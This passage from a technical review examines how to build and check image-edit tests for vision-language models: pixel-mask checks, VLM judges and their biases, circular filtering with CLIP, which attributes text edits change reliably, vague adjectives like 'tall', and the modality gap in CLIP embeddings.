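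The procedure also counts changed pixels without checking what they show. If the instruction was to turn a red light green, an edit that turns it blue passes. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the instruction was to replace an oval rugby ball with a round football. The tested model still answered "rugby" and mentioned an oval ball, which counted as a failure. If the editor had instead drawn an oval ball with a football's markings, the edit would probably have passed, and the model would have been marked wrong for describing the picture correctly. No later step would catch this, because the language model that scores the answers receives only text and is told to assume that every edit worked.

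Good edits can also fail the check. The warping step removes small shifts introduced by the editor, but it might also pull a dumpling that was edited to be triangular partway back to its old outline before the program counts the pixels. If an edit enlarges an object, the object extends beyond its original mask, and the program treats part of the intended change as a side effect.

The method doesn't suit global attributes such as style, lighting, weather and season. The instruction "make it a watercolour", for example, includes no object to mask. If the detector picks out the dumpling anyway, nearly every pixel outside the mask changes too, and a perfect edit fails. If the mask covers the whole picture, no pixels are left outside it to check, so any edit that changes over a tenth of the pixels can pass, even one that adds a second dumpling. It may be better to compare the content of the two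 pictures, for instance by running an object detector on both and checking whether it finds the same objects in the same places.

Two people judged whether 128 edits were valid. The automatic check agreed with one of them on 89.8% of the edits and with the other on 95.3%, and the two people agreed with each other on 86.7%. These rates are less impressive than they look because both people accepted most of the edits. One accepted at least 100 and the other at least 112, so a check that approved everything would have agreed with them at least 78.1% and 87.5% of the time. Ding and colleagues don't report separately how many bad edits passed and how many good edits failed. A tester needs both figures because a bad edit that passes can look like an error by the tested model, while rejecting a good edit only makes the test smaller.

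### Asking another model

A VLM is the most flexible checker because it can compare the original image, the instruction and the edited image directly, but the wording of the questions matters. One common score, semantic consistency, covers both following the instruction and avoiding excessive changes, according to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026). A low score therefore doesn't show which of the two failed. Other scoring schemes rate preservation separately. *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026) uses yes/no questions. The VLM first judges whether the edit was possible, for example whether the object is visible in the original, and only then judges whether the result shows the edit. It must describe the relevant area in a short sentence before each verdict.

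Yosef and colleagues asked several VLMs yes/no questions about their edits. Always answering "yes, it followed the instruction" would have been right for 85% of the edits, so the reported scores seem to weight good and bad edits equally, which makes 50% the chance level. Gemini 1.5 scored highest on whether the edit followed the instruction, at 70.3%. On whether the edit had significant artefacts, GPT-4o scored 65.7% and the other models between 48% and 59%. GPT-4o detected 47% of the edits that had not followed the instruction and Qwen2.5-VL detected 39%, while most of the others detected 30% or fewer. A tester relying on any of these models would have let over half the failed edits into the test.

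The models did even worse when they had to list every difference between the two pictures. GPT-4o found 12% of the differences people had listed, and 60% of the differences it reported matched nothing on the human list. "Remove" edits were especially hard for most models, perhaps because there is no new object to find.

Close-ups may help a VLM check an edit. Yosef and colleagues built a program that has a VLM describe the edited area at three zoom levels, then combines the descriptions with the edit instruction. Its output correctly identified the main difference in 75% of cases, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's prompt did not include the instruction. Since 85% of the edits followed their instructions, repeating the instruction might have done about as well as the program.

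A VLM can also be too lenient about success and too strict about preservation. *ImageEdit-R1* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores with those of three people on 100 edits. GPT-4o gave an average of 3.43 out of 4 for carrying out the instruction, while the people gave 2.84. It gave 2.26 out of 3 for preservation, while they gave 2.73. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.66 for instruction and 0.59 for preservation, so it ranked the edits fairly similarly, but a cut-off chosen for human scores would be wrong for GPT-4o's.

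Most of these VLMs date from 2024, but newer ones still miss many errors. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 on over 4,000 deliberately altered outputs, about 2,400 of them images. To make the images, Google's image model drew a picture for each of 750 prompts and then edited errors into it, such as a blue car where the prompt asked for a red one or a shadow that points towards the light. Human reviewers sorted the results into real errors, which should lower the image's score, and harmless changes, which should not.

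| How the VLM judged the image | Errors missed | Harmless changes ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, one overall score | 46–55% | 55–68% |
| Alone, a score for each quality | 33–47% | 43–60% |
| Beside the correct image, one overall verdict | 32–36% | 20–35% |
| Beside the correct image, a verdict for each quality | 18–26% | 11–19% |
| Scored against the correct image as a reference | 22–30% | 30–36% |

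Comparing two images side by side catches the most errors, but the VLM then usually prefers one image even when the difference is harmless. This comparison also requires a correct version of the edit, which a tester rarely has. When images were scored alone, Khan and colleagues counted an error as missed only if the score stayed the same. A score that rose after the error would count as a detection, so the true rate of misses may be somewhat higher. The VLMs judged each image against a prompt, without an original photograph or an edit instruction. Seeing the original might make some errors easier to spot.

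Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest errors to detect. This matters for shape edits because an editor can easily leave the old shadow behind. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Sometimes a VLM's explanation described the error but its score was no lower. *SIA* (2026) similarly reports a judge that gave a high score while marking the edit as undetected. Testers who ask for both an explanation and a score can at least set aside answers in which the two conflict.

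In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested how easily irrelevant details sway a VLM that judges edits. Using 1,196 edits and 13 cues meant to leave the requested edit intact, they compared five judges' ratings with and without each cue. A false statement that most evaluators liked the edit raised every judge's ratings. When the judges had to choose between two edits, swapping the order reversed up to 60.9% of Qwen3.5's decisions, compared with 10.5% when the researchers repeated the same question. Asking in both orders and keeping only the consistent answers removes this effect but leaves far fewer usable comparisons.

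A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture changed the ratings more than any adjustment to the whole picture, such as its brightness. A stray sticker is a side effect, so a lower preservation score would be correct. But the ratings for following the instruction also changed. For three of the judges, they moved by about one point out of ten, well above those judges' ordinary variation of 0.2 to 0.4 points. A side effect can therefore change a VLM's answer about whether the edit succeeded, even when the tester asks about side effects separately.

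### When one encoder does every job

A check is circular if the model that approves an edit also helped make it, or is the model being tested. LANCE filtered its edits with CLIP, which was also one of the models it tested. CLIP may also have helped make the edits, because LANCE made them with Stable Diffusion, and early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

Suppose CLIP's text encoder places "triangular gyoza" very close to "samosa" because captions connect triangles with samosas. An editor that works from this embedding may draw something that looks like a samosa. The picture passes the CLIP filter because its embedding has moved toward that of the text. CLIP then labels it a samosa, and the tester concludes that CLIP depends on shape. The edit, the filter and the label agree because they all come from the same association, but nobody has established that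 the picture shows a gyoza.

Filtering can distort a test even if every edit is faithful. Suppose an editor makes 100 correct edits and CLIP can detect the change in 60 of them. A CLIP filter keeps those 60 and discards as failures the 40 that would have exposed CLIP's weakness. If the task is to match each picture with its new caption, CLIP now scores close to 100%, while an equally capable model that makes unrelated mistakes scores about 60%. If the task is to keep the same label despite an irrelevant edit, the filter probably puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because it keeps the changes to which CLIP responds most clearly.

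Using a judge from the same model family that made the edits raises a similar concern. In Khan and colleagues' study, Gemini models produced the correct images, wrote the instructions for adding errors and made those edits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best judge of images in most settings. It may be the strongest judge, or it may notice errors made by related models more easily. The study can't separate these explanations.

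Testers can reduce the risk by trying the checker on edits whose faults they already know. Before Huang and colleagues used VLMs to confirm that their cues had left the edits intact, they measured how often each VLM wrongly flagged pictures with a cue of zero strength. They also measured how often it correctly flagged pictures in which they had blurred the edited region or partly restored the original. One of the VLMs came from a model family that none of the judges belonged to. When a checker tests for both success and preservation, an untouched copy of the original should pass only the preservation test, and an unrelated picture of the target should pass only the success test.

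A model from another company is not always independent. Gemma and Qwen models, for example, both use vision encoders from the SigLIP family. For some attributes, a tester can avoid encoders by measuring the image directly. They can compute the average brightness of a dog's fur from the pixels, or trace a dumpling's outline by hand and count the corners.

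## Which attributes can text change reliably?

Image editors follow text much more reliably when it names a colour, material or shape than when it specifies how many objects to show. The evidence doesn't yet support ranking the attributes for embedding shifts, because results for the same attribute differ widely between sets of photographs. Tests of embedding shifts often include viewpoint, but tests of editors seldom do, and few tests of either cover size.

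### Comparing an embedding path with a series of pictures

A shifted embedding has no corresponding picture to inspect, so Yang and colleagues tested the shifts using series of pictures in which one attribute changes gradually, such as a samosa that starts triangular and ends round. They fitted a curve through CLIP's embeddings of the pictures in each series, then checked whether the text-specified rotation predicted the same label changes as the curve.

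The curve is an arc of a great circle, the equivalent on a sphere of a straight line. It has to start at $z_0$, the embedding of the first picture, and pass as close as possible to the others. If picture $k$ has the embedding $z_k$ and sits at extent $\varphi_k$, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\lVert \gamma^{\text{ref}}(\varphi_k) - z_k\rVert^2$$

For the arc and for the rotation, they calculated the invariance probability, the share of the range on which the original label holds. The mean absolute discrepancy is the average difference between the two over $N$ photographs:

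$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|P_i^{\text{ref}} - P_i\right|$$

Suppose one photograph keeps its label for 60% of the arc and 75% of the rotation, a difference of 15 percentage points. A second photograph keeps its label throughout both, a difference of 0. The mean absolute discrepancy is then 7.5 percentage points.

This measure compares only how much of each path keeps the label. The discrepancy is zero even if the samosa turns into a gyoza on the arc and a spring roll on the rotation, as long as both changes happen at the same extent.

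Yang and colleagues compared three paths with the arc. The baseline is ExactLine's straight-line blend of the first and last pictures in the series. The other two both follow the rotation, but one stops at the target prompt (the text endpoint) and the other at the angle of the last picture (the image endpoint). The table shows some of the discrepancies, in per cent.

| Attribute and subject | Pictures | Straight-line blend | Text endpoint | Image endpoint |
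|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, flowers | generated | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Texture, pets | generated | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Colour, food | generated | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Colour, cars | real | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Colour, textures | real | 29.9 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| Viewpoint, cars | real | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Viewpoint, aircraft | real | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Background, cars | real | 21.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
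| Background, aircraft | real | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Style, mixed objects (Caltech101) | real | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |

Text is clearly better than blending for changing the shape of flowers, where the blend looks like a double exposure. Yang and colleagues say their method consistently beats ExactLine, the blending method, which is true of the image endpoint apart from two ties at zero. The text endpoint did worse than the blend for aircraft backgrounds, Caltech101 styles and the colour of generated food. These differences are small and reported without margins of error, so text may simply have offered no advantage there.

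The text endpoint's discrepancy varies too much within each attribute to rank the attributes by reliability. For viewpoint, it was 8.2% on cars and 26.8% on aircraft. For colour, it was 11.3% on cars and 21.3% on textures. Even within flowers, it was 6.5% for colours that occur in the dataset and 9.4% for colours that don't. A tester who gets good results changing the colour of cars can't assume that the same wording will work for the colour of fabric.

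Comparing the two endpoints helps to locate the error. For car colour, using the image endpoint cut the discrepancy from 11.3% to 6.2%, so almost half of it came from stopping at the wrong angle. For aircraft viewpoint, the image endpoint made no improvement, so either the two prompts define the wrong direction for that change or the series of aircraft pictures is a poor reference. The comparison unfairly favours the image endpoint, because it uses the last picture of the same series that defines the arc.

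The only test of size used a collection of textures, where "size" presumably refers to the scale of the pattern rather than the size of an object. The discrepancy was 18.5% for the blend and 8.1% with the image endpoint. Yang and colleagues did not test count, so there is no comparable evidence that rotating an embedding from "two dumplings" to "three dumplings" changes the count as intended.

### Perfect scores where nothing flips

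In 9 of the 34 comparisons, both endpoints had a discrepancy of exactly zero. In these cases the label almost certainly never changed on either path, because two paths would hardly ever flip at exactly the same extent for every photograph. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show only that the method avoids false flips, and provide little evidence that it can find the extent at which a real flip occurs.

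A path that never left the original photograph would also score zero in these nine cases. Since the rotation moves a typical CLIP embedding only a little, it has an advantage wherever the correct answer is "no flip". For the shape of real food, for example, the blend had a discrepancy of 14.7% and both rotations had none, but this doesn't show that the rotations made the food's embedding any rounder or more triangular. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their method with an unmoved embedding, a comparison that would have shown how much of the advantage comes from moving less.

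Counting zeros lowers the text endpoint's average discrepancy most for viewpoint, where four of the eight comparisons are zero. Without them, the average doubles from about 7% to about 14%.

The average error can also be low even when some photographs have large errors, because photographs that never flip bring it down. If four in five photographs keep their label on both paths, a mean discrepancy of 8.7% implies an average error of 43.5 points for the remaining fifth. Readers can't tell from the published averages whether the flower-shape result is a small error on every flower or a large one on a few.

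Yang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each path and the arc, a measure that doesn't depend on flips. Both rotations were closer to the arc than ExactLine was. An unmoved embedding might also score well if the arc is short.

### How the picture series were made

For the generated series, Yang and colleagues chose three classes from each of three datasets and asked multimodal language models, including GPT models and Seedream, to change one attribute step by step. They had first tried older generators, but StyleGAN and CycleGAN often produced unrealistic pictures of unfamiliar objects, and InstructPix2Pix often added visible artefacts or turned the object into something else. Even with the newer models, they discarded series with severe artefacts, a changed identity or edits to the wrong thing. They don't report how many they discarded, so the results for an attribute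 that is hard to edit may come only from the few series that were clean.

The real series involved more choices. For classes covering at least a tenth of each dataset, the researchers grouped the photographs by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. They wrote prompts for plausible variations, such as flower colours, and ranked the groups by how close they were to each prompt in CLIP's embedding space. They then picked representative photographs from the top groups by hand and ordered them to show a gradual change. They say automatic ranking alone let through outliers and groups in which the attribute was mixed with something else.

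This makes the comparison partly circular. CLIP helped select pictures progressively nearer to a prompt, and the test then checks whether moving towards that prompt in CLIP's space gives similar results. If CLIP associates "red" with sports cars, the "red" group may consist largely of sports cars, and the reference arc and the rotation will both contain the same error. The blend doesn't use the prompts, so it doesn't benefit from this circularity. The 26.8% for aircraft viewpoint looks worse as a result, because the test should have favoured the text.

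All the results also come from one model, OpenAI's 2021 ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. For example, a low discrepancy for texture in this model is not evidence about SigLIP 2, whose encoders were trained on different data.

### Whether photographs and prompts order the words alike

Yang and colleagues separately tested the link between text and images without using a series of pictures. For photographs from a subset of ImageNet, they wrote families of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of a red bird" and "a photo of a green bird". They used the prompt most similar to each photograph as the anchor, then ranked the remaining prompts twice, by similarity to the anchor and by similarity to the photograph.

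Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$n$ is the number of prompts in the ranking, and $d$ is the difference between a prompt's two ranks. A $\rho$ of 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite orders. Suppose the anchor is "red" and the text encoder ranks the other colours as orange, pink, brown and green. If the photograph's order is orange, brown, pink and green, pink and brown each differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8.

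Yang and colleagues found photographs with a correlation close to 1 for every kind of attribute, including colour, material and style, but they say the quality of the text proxies varies between concepts and photographs. They plot the spread for each family without stating a typical value. The best cases are weak evidence on their own, because short rankings can agree by luck. With four prompts to rank, 1 random order in 24 gives a perfect correlation.

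Families that combined two attributes, such as colour and style, tended to have higher correlations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra word adds context and makes the meaning more specific. Such lists may also be easier to order, since a prompt that shares one of its two attributes with the anchor will usually rank above a prompt that shares neither. But a tester who wants to isolate colour can't add a change of style just to get a better correlation.

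This check used only unedited photographs. It shows whether a picture of a red bird scores higher for "orange" than for "green", as the text encoder's order would suggest, but not whether editing the bird to be green would move the picture's embedding from "red" towards "green".

### Editing small objects

For edits of the picture itself, Hong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *DLEBench*, compared seven kinds of instruction. They gave ten editors 1,889 instructions to change small objects, most of which covered less than 1% of the picture. Gemini 3 Pro then graded how well each edit followed its instruction, on four levels:

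1. The editor missed the object or left it effectively unchanged.
2. It found the object but made the wrong kind of change.
3. It made the right change but also altered something else about the object.
4. It made the right change and nothing else.

The published averages imply that the levels are worth 0, 33, 67 and 100 points. The share of flawless edits can't be higher than the score but can be lower, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the edits succeeded.

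| Instruction | Number of edits | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-Image-1 | Average of all ten editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an object | 577 | 60 | 66 | 47 |
| Change the material | 84 | 60 | 54 | 41 |
| Change the shape | 23 | 55 | 54 | 35 |
| Replace an object | 47 | 48 | 46 | 35 |
| Change the colour | 699 | 49 | 40 | 32 |
| Change written text | 455 | 55 | 40 | 27 |
| Change the count | 24 | 15 | 18 | 9 |

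Nearly every editor scores lowest on count, by a wide margin. There were only 24 edits, but that alone doesn't explain so large a gap. Most failures were worse than near misses such as four cups instead of three. A wrong number still earns 33 points, so Gemini's average of 15 means it scored zero on at least 13 of the 24 edits. At most three can have been flawless. Hong and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of isolating and counting several small objects at once. The scoring is also strict for groups, because the worst result among the target objects determines the grade.

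The order of the other attributes is less certain. Surprisingly, colour scored below shape, even though recolouring an object doesn't require new surroundings. The shape score is based on only 23 edits, and the instructions concerned different objects in different photographs, so the objects to be recoloured may have been harder to find.

Finding the object was a large part of the problem. For five of the ten editors, including Qwen-Edit, the most common result was a missed or unchanged object. Gemini usually found the object but often altered more than the instruction asked, which is worse than no edit when testing a VLM. One such edit turned a red bus yellow as requested but also changed the writing on its windows and the icons on its body.

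A tester can avoid many of these failures by editing a crop instead of the whole photograph. Hong and colleagues did this to make their reference pictures. Annotators drew a box around each object, a program widened the box to include some of the surroundings, and Gemini 3 Pro edited only that crop before it went back into the photograph. The program added proportionally more surroundings for smaller objects, because tight crops had left visible seams. People checked the results and allowed up to three new attempts. Of 2,043 original samples, 1,889 (92%) remained at the end of the process. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in locating a small target rather than in changing it, although 92% is the rate after retries, not for a single attempt.

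These scores need some caution because Gemini 3 Pro was one of the editors tested, and it also made the reference pictures and judged the results. The headline ranking also favors editors that change little, because Hong and colleagues average the score for following the instruction with a score for leaving the rest of the picture alone. An editor that returned every photograph untouched would score 0 and 100, for an average of 50, and would beat seven of the ten editors. This is partly why Bagel-Think ranks second with an average of 61, despite scoring 36 for following instructions and 86 for preservation. A tester choosing an editor should compare the two scores separately.

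### What is left after filtering

Most testers can discard failed edits as long as enough good ones remain. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to make pictures that contradict a VLM's training priors, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Two people labelled each picture without knowing what it was supposed to show. The researchers kept a picture only if both people gave the intended label and confirmed that it met the quality criteria.

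Blind labelling is a stricter check than asking people whether an edit followed its instruction. A person who has read "three legs" may see three legs in an ambiguous picture, while someone who counts them without having read the instruction may get two or four.

The first version of the test set had 110 pictures with altered leg counts, 120 with altered animal colours, 120 with altered sign shapes, 80 with altered directions (objects facing up or down) and 80 with altered positions (one object above or below another). So text can produce convincing edits of all five kinds, including small counts. The totals don't show which kind was easiest, because the researchers balanced the labels and reduced the sets after checking them. They also don't show how many attempts each accepted picture took.

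The leg counts went no higher than five. For larger numbers, Wang and colleagues used synthetic pictures of simple flat shapes, with 50 pictures for each count from 8 to 16. The number of objects in such pictures is exact by construction, so testers who don't need photographs can use them to avoid the editors' weakness with counts.

In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) started with 5,079 questions about photographs. For each question, a VLM chose a wrong answer that a single local edit could make true and wrote the editing instruction. Qwen-Image-3.0 then edited the photograph. Sun and colleagues report that editing succeeded in 4,396 cases, or 86.6%. This overall rate is easy to misread because it covers only edits that the VLM chose.

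This figure probably counts usable images rather than correct edits, since the paper describes no check of what the pictures showed up to this step. The missing 683 cases could be failed requests to the editor, or questions for which the first VLM found no suitable edit. A second VLM then compared each edited picture with its original and accepted the pair only if the correct answer had changed as planned and the rest of the scene had stayed the same. It accepted 2,959 pairs, or 67.3% of the edited pictures and 58.3% of the original questions.

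Even 67.3% may overstate how often a first attempt works. When the second VLM rejected a pair, the first one rewrote the instruction, so some accepted pairs may have come from later attempts. The instructions were also easier than average, because the first VLM had to avoid tiny details, changes of camera viewpoint and major changes to the scene. Finally, a VLM made the final decision, and VLM judges make errors.

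The accepted edits covered colour, shape, count, position and the presence or absence of objects, and no single type dominated. But Sun and colleagues sorted the edits by type only after filtering, so the published figures cannot be used to tell whether some types, such as count edits, failed more often than others, such as colour edits.

Discarding bad edits is cheap, since the whole editing run cost about 643 yuan, or roughly 0.2 yuan per accepted pair. A more serious problem is that the remaining images may not be typical. If an editor can change the number of large, well-separated cups but not of cups in a crowded cupboard, a filtered counting test will contain mostly easy scenes, and the tested model will seem better at counting than it is.

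These rates all apply to a single finished edit. A graded series is harder because every picture in it has to pass. If each picture in a five-picture series had an independent 67.3% chance of passing, only about 14% of series would be complete. Failures probably cluster in the same photographs, so the true figure should be higher, but a series should still fail more often than a single edit.

### Size, style and viewpoint

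Neither Hong and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report a success rate for style or object size. Hong and colleagues say their test set has no instructions to move, resize or rotate an object, because they built it from existing questions that rarely ask about such things.

*PaintBench* (2026), which scores precise edits with a fixed calculation instead of a judge, covers moving an object. The best editor scored 78.2 for geometric transformations and 79.0 for colour changes. InstructPix2Pix, the oldest editor in the comparison, scored 4.7 and 1.9 respectively. For these two kinds of edit, the choice of editor mattered far more than the choice of attribute, so an older editor's success rate is a poor guide to a current one's.

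Size changes may also be harder to check than colour changes. *GEditBench v2* (2026) lists results by edit type for six models that judge edits, and the figures appear to measure how well each one judges. Five of the six scored lower on size than on colour, including Gemini 3 Pro, with 83.5 for size and 92.9 for colour. A VLM can recognise a red cup without seeing the original image, but it has to compare the two images to tell whether a cup has grown by a fifth.

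The evidence has a gap on viewpoint, partly because Sun and colleagues excluded new camera angles in advance. The direction edits by Wang and colleagues come closest, but they turn the object to face up or down and leave the camera in place. To show a new camera angle, an editor must invent the hidden side of the object and redraw everything behind it. Almost no pixel stays the same, so a tester can't check preservation by comparing the two pictures directly. When the exact angle matters, photographing the object on a turntable or using a renderer is still safer.

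## How can the words misstate the visual change?

Discarding failed edits leaves pictures that match their text, but the text may not match what the tester meant. Some words could describe several different visual changes. Others are clear to people, but the text encoder turns them into a poor direction. Even with a well-chosen word, the way a tester pairs two prompts can lower a label's score for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

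### Big for a mouse

Words such as "big", "tall" and "heavy" describe an object relative to a comparison class, the group of things the speaker has in mind, so a big mouse is smaller than a small elephant. Kennedy calls these words relative adjectives in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, a chapter on vague words. The threshold for counting as "tall" changes with the comparison class, and it is also blurred. If a bowl is tall, a bowl one millimetre shorter seems tall too, and repeating that step often enough would make every bowl tall.

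Whether something counts as "tall" depends on what it is compared with. A target prompt such as "a photo of a tall bowl" doesn't specify the comparison, so the meaning depends on what the text encoder learned from captions. An editing instruction such as "Make the dumpling big" is also ambiguous, since it could mean bigger than the other dumplings on the plate or big enough to fill the picture. Comparatives and measurements avoid this problem. Someone who is 90 cm tall is taller than someone who is 89.5 cm tall, even if neither is tall, and "six feet tall" specifies a height.

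Some adjectives have a natural end point, as Kennedy shows with comparisons. If one line is straighter than another, the second isn't straight, because "straight" requires the top of the scale (or near enough, in ordinary speech). If one line is more bent than another, the first is bent, because any amount of bend counts. But knowing that one person is taller than another doesn't establish whether either is tall. An extent of 1 can therefore mean something definite for "straight", whereas for "tall" it is only the point where the prompt lies. "Triangular" seems to behave like "straight", since "completely triangular" sounds normal and "completely tall" doesn't.

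The same difference affects graded instructions. "Slightly bent" means bent by a small amount, but according to Kennedy, "slightly long" can only mean slightly too long for some purpose, which depends on the situation. A tester who writes "slightly", "fairly" and "very" in front of every adjective is therefore not requesting the same kind of change each time.

*Is the Red Square Big?* (Pezzelle and Fernández, 2019) tested whether models that combine images and text could learn to judge an object as big or small relative to the rest of the scene. The models could learn the rule, but they did worse as the tasks became more complex, and they didn't learn a general meaning of "big" that they could combine with other words. These models are much older than current VLMs, so the result mainly shows why a test of size needs other objects in the picture. Without them, even a person couldn't tell whether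 the edited object is big.

A tester can replace an adjective such as "tall" with a quantity, such as scaling the object by 1.5, but only if software does the scaling, because editors may not follow numbers in their instructions. A tester can also use a reference photograph to show how tall the object should be. For a rotation, the photograph sets only the angle at which the edit stops, so it can't correct a wrong direction.

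Human judgement can calibrate the scale if the question suits the word. People should answer more consistently when asked which of two neighbouring pictures shows the taller bowl than when asked whether a bowl is tall. Kennedy warns that comparatives may be less precise for words with several dimensions, such as "clever", and "old" probably has the same problem. If one car has more rust and another has a more dated design, people could reasonably disagree about which looks older.

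"Old" is also difficult because its visual meaning depends on what it describes. An old face has wrinkles, an old photograph may be brown and faded, and "an old car" can mean a worn car or a vintage one. An editor that replaces a modern car with a vintage model has followed the instruction, but it has also changed the car's shape and colour, and perhaps the street. These changes come with the word because people tend to photograph and caption such features together. Naming the visible change ("rusty paint") removes much of the ambiguity, but the tester can't then present a result about rust as a finding about age.

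### When the true label changes too

Suppose an editor makes a gyoza so triangular that CLIP classifies it as a samosa. This is an error if the label is supposed to record what the original dish was, but it may be right if the label is supposed to record the best guess from the picture. A gyoza folded into a triangle has the same dough and filling, so its cook would still call it a gyoza. But the photograph doesn't show the filling, and someone shown only the edited picture might well say "samosa".

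Changing some attributes changes the correct label by definition. A puppy aged by ten years is no longer a puppy, and a square made twice as wide is a rectangle. A bowl stretched upwards eventually becomes a vase, though few people could say exactly when. A model that kept its original answer in these cases would be wrong. A certificate doesn't distinguish a correct change of answer from a mistake.

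The most direct remedy is to have people name the object in the edited pictures without telling them the instruction or the original label. The tester can then compare where most people change their answer with where the model does. If most people call the dumpling a gyoza until an extent of 0.9 and the model switches at 0.6, the model disagrees with people on the pictures between 0.6 and 0.9 and agrees with them above 0.9.

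Embedding shifts produce no pictures. As a partial substitute, Yang and colleagues suggest projecting the embeddings of real photographs onto the plane of the two prompts, which places the photographs on the same scale of extents. If the prompts have a similarity of 0.9, the range runs from the source prompt at 0° to the target at 25.8°. A photograph of a fairly triangular gyoza that scores 0.31 against the source and 0.33 against the target then lies at 20.7°, or 0.80 of the range. If people still call it a gyoza but the label along the path has already changed to "samosa" by that point, the tester has some evidence of a mismatch.

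That evidence is limited because the photograph's embedding matches the path only in angle and may differ in other ways. The human threshold also depends on whom the tester asks, since someone who has never eaten gyoza may call anything triangular and golden a samosa. It's safer to report the share of people who chose each label than to pick one correct answer.

### The gap between pictures and sentences

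Even an unambiguous word passes through the text encoder, so the modality gap can still distort the test. Liang and colleagues first described the gap in 2022. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), Liang and colleagues suspected that random initialisation places each encoder's embeddings in a separate narrow cone, and that training then keeps the cones apart.

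Later papers have attributed the modality gap to the training objective, mismatched pairs, too little training, and captions that carry different information from their pictures. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which moving the two groups of embeddings towards each other increased the training loss. That would explain why training doesn't close the gap, but not how the gap forms. According to the paper, that mechanism is still unexplained.

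The geometry of the gap between image and text embeddings is clearer than its cause. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) compared the average image embedding with the average text embedding in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using CLIP and SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the two averages. An embedding's position along this direction was enough to tell perfectly whether it came from an image or from text.

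This is fairly good for directions taken from two prompts, because both prompts lie on the text side of the gap and subtracting one from the other cancels what they share. The cancellation is incomplete in Yang and colleagues' rotation. If two prompts have a similarity of 0.9 and the same position along the gap, the second axis of the rotation plane keeps about 23% of that position.

The gap also affects the classifier. Let $v$ be the gap direction and $b$ the average position of images along it. Subtracting this average from an image embedding $z$ changes its score for label $c$ as follows:

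$$\langle z - b\,v,\ u_c\rangle = \langle z, u_c\rangle - b\,\langle v, u_c\rangle$$

The last term depends on the label's prompt but not on the photograph. Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is 0.4 and the gyoza and samosa prompts lie at −0.30 and −0.35 along the gap. The gap then contributes −0.12 to every gyoza score and −0.14 to every samosa score. If a photograph scores 0.31 for gyoza and 0.27 for samosa, half of the 0.04 lead comes from the gap, and that 0.02 would be the same for any photograph.

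When Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average in this way, 27.07% of predictions changed, although accuracy fell only from 60.71% to 58.65%. Of all predictions, 7.82% went from right to wrong, 5.76% went from wrong to right, and about 13.5% moved from one wrong label to another. Because this constant affects so many predictions, it can also change how large an edit must be before the label flips.

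Reducing the gap between image and text embeddings can raise or lower classification accuracy, depending on the method. Subtracting the full average of each kind of embedding and rescaling the results to length one raised accuracy by 2.47 points. Deleting only the gap direction and then rescaling lowered it by 9.14 points.

A correction also changes the model being tested, so if people will use an unmodified CLIP, a flip measured on corrected embeddings is a result for a different classifier. The correction also removes only the difference in averages. Sharma and Saxena find structure related to meaning even after removing the gap direction, so the text direction for "triangular" may still differ from the way image embeddings move. The misalignment budget $\delta$ allows for such errors in principle, but the tester doesn't learn from it how large they are.

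### Which word belongs to which object

CLIP's text encoder is poor at capturing how the words in a description relate to each other. *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (Anis, Ali and Sarfraz, 2025) cites earlier work by Lewis and colleagues in which CLIP models could not reliably distinguish "cube behind sphere" from "sphere behind cube". The encoder has the same problem with attribute binding, which means matching each property to the right object. "A triangular gyoza on a round plate" and "a round gyoza on a triangular plate" contain the same words, so an encoder that mostly captures which words are present will give them similar embeddings.

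The semantic plane makes this worse because its second axis always has length one, however little the target prompt adds to the source. When the prompts have a similarity of 0.9, the added part has length 0.44 and the formula stretches it 2.3 times. At a similarity of 0.99, the added part has length 0.14 and the formula stretches it about seven times, along with any encoder quirk in it. The target prompt is then only 8° from the source, so the embedding hardly moves, and a stable label may look like robustness when the test made only a small change.

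Using a single object per prompt avoids most binding errors, but it also rules out tests of position and of relations between objects. For those tests, a program or an image editor has to rearrange the picture itself. The largest CLIP model did badly on VisMin's pairs with swapped objects, which suggests that the tested model may fail to detect this kind of change.

Models fail even more clearly on negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested CLIP-style models by having them choose the correct caption for a picture from several options, some of which said that an object was absent. The models did well when the correct caption was a plain statement, but often scored far below chance when it was a negation. They tended to pick captions such as "This image does not include a dog" for pictures that did include a dog, apparently responding to "dog" and ignoring "not".

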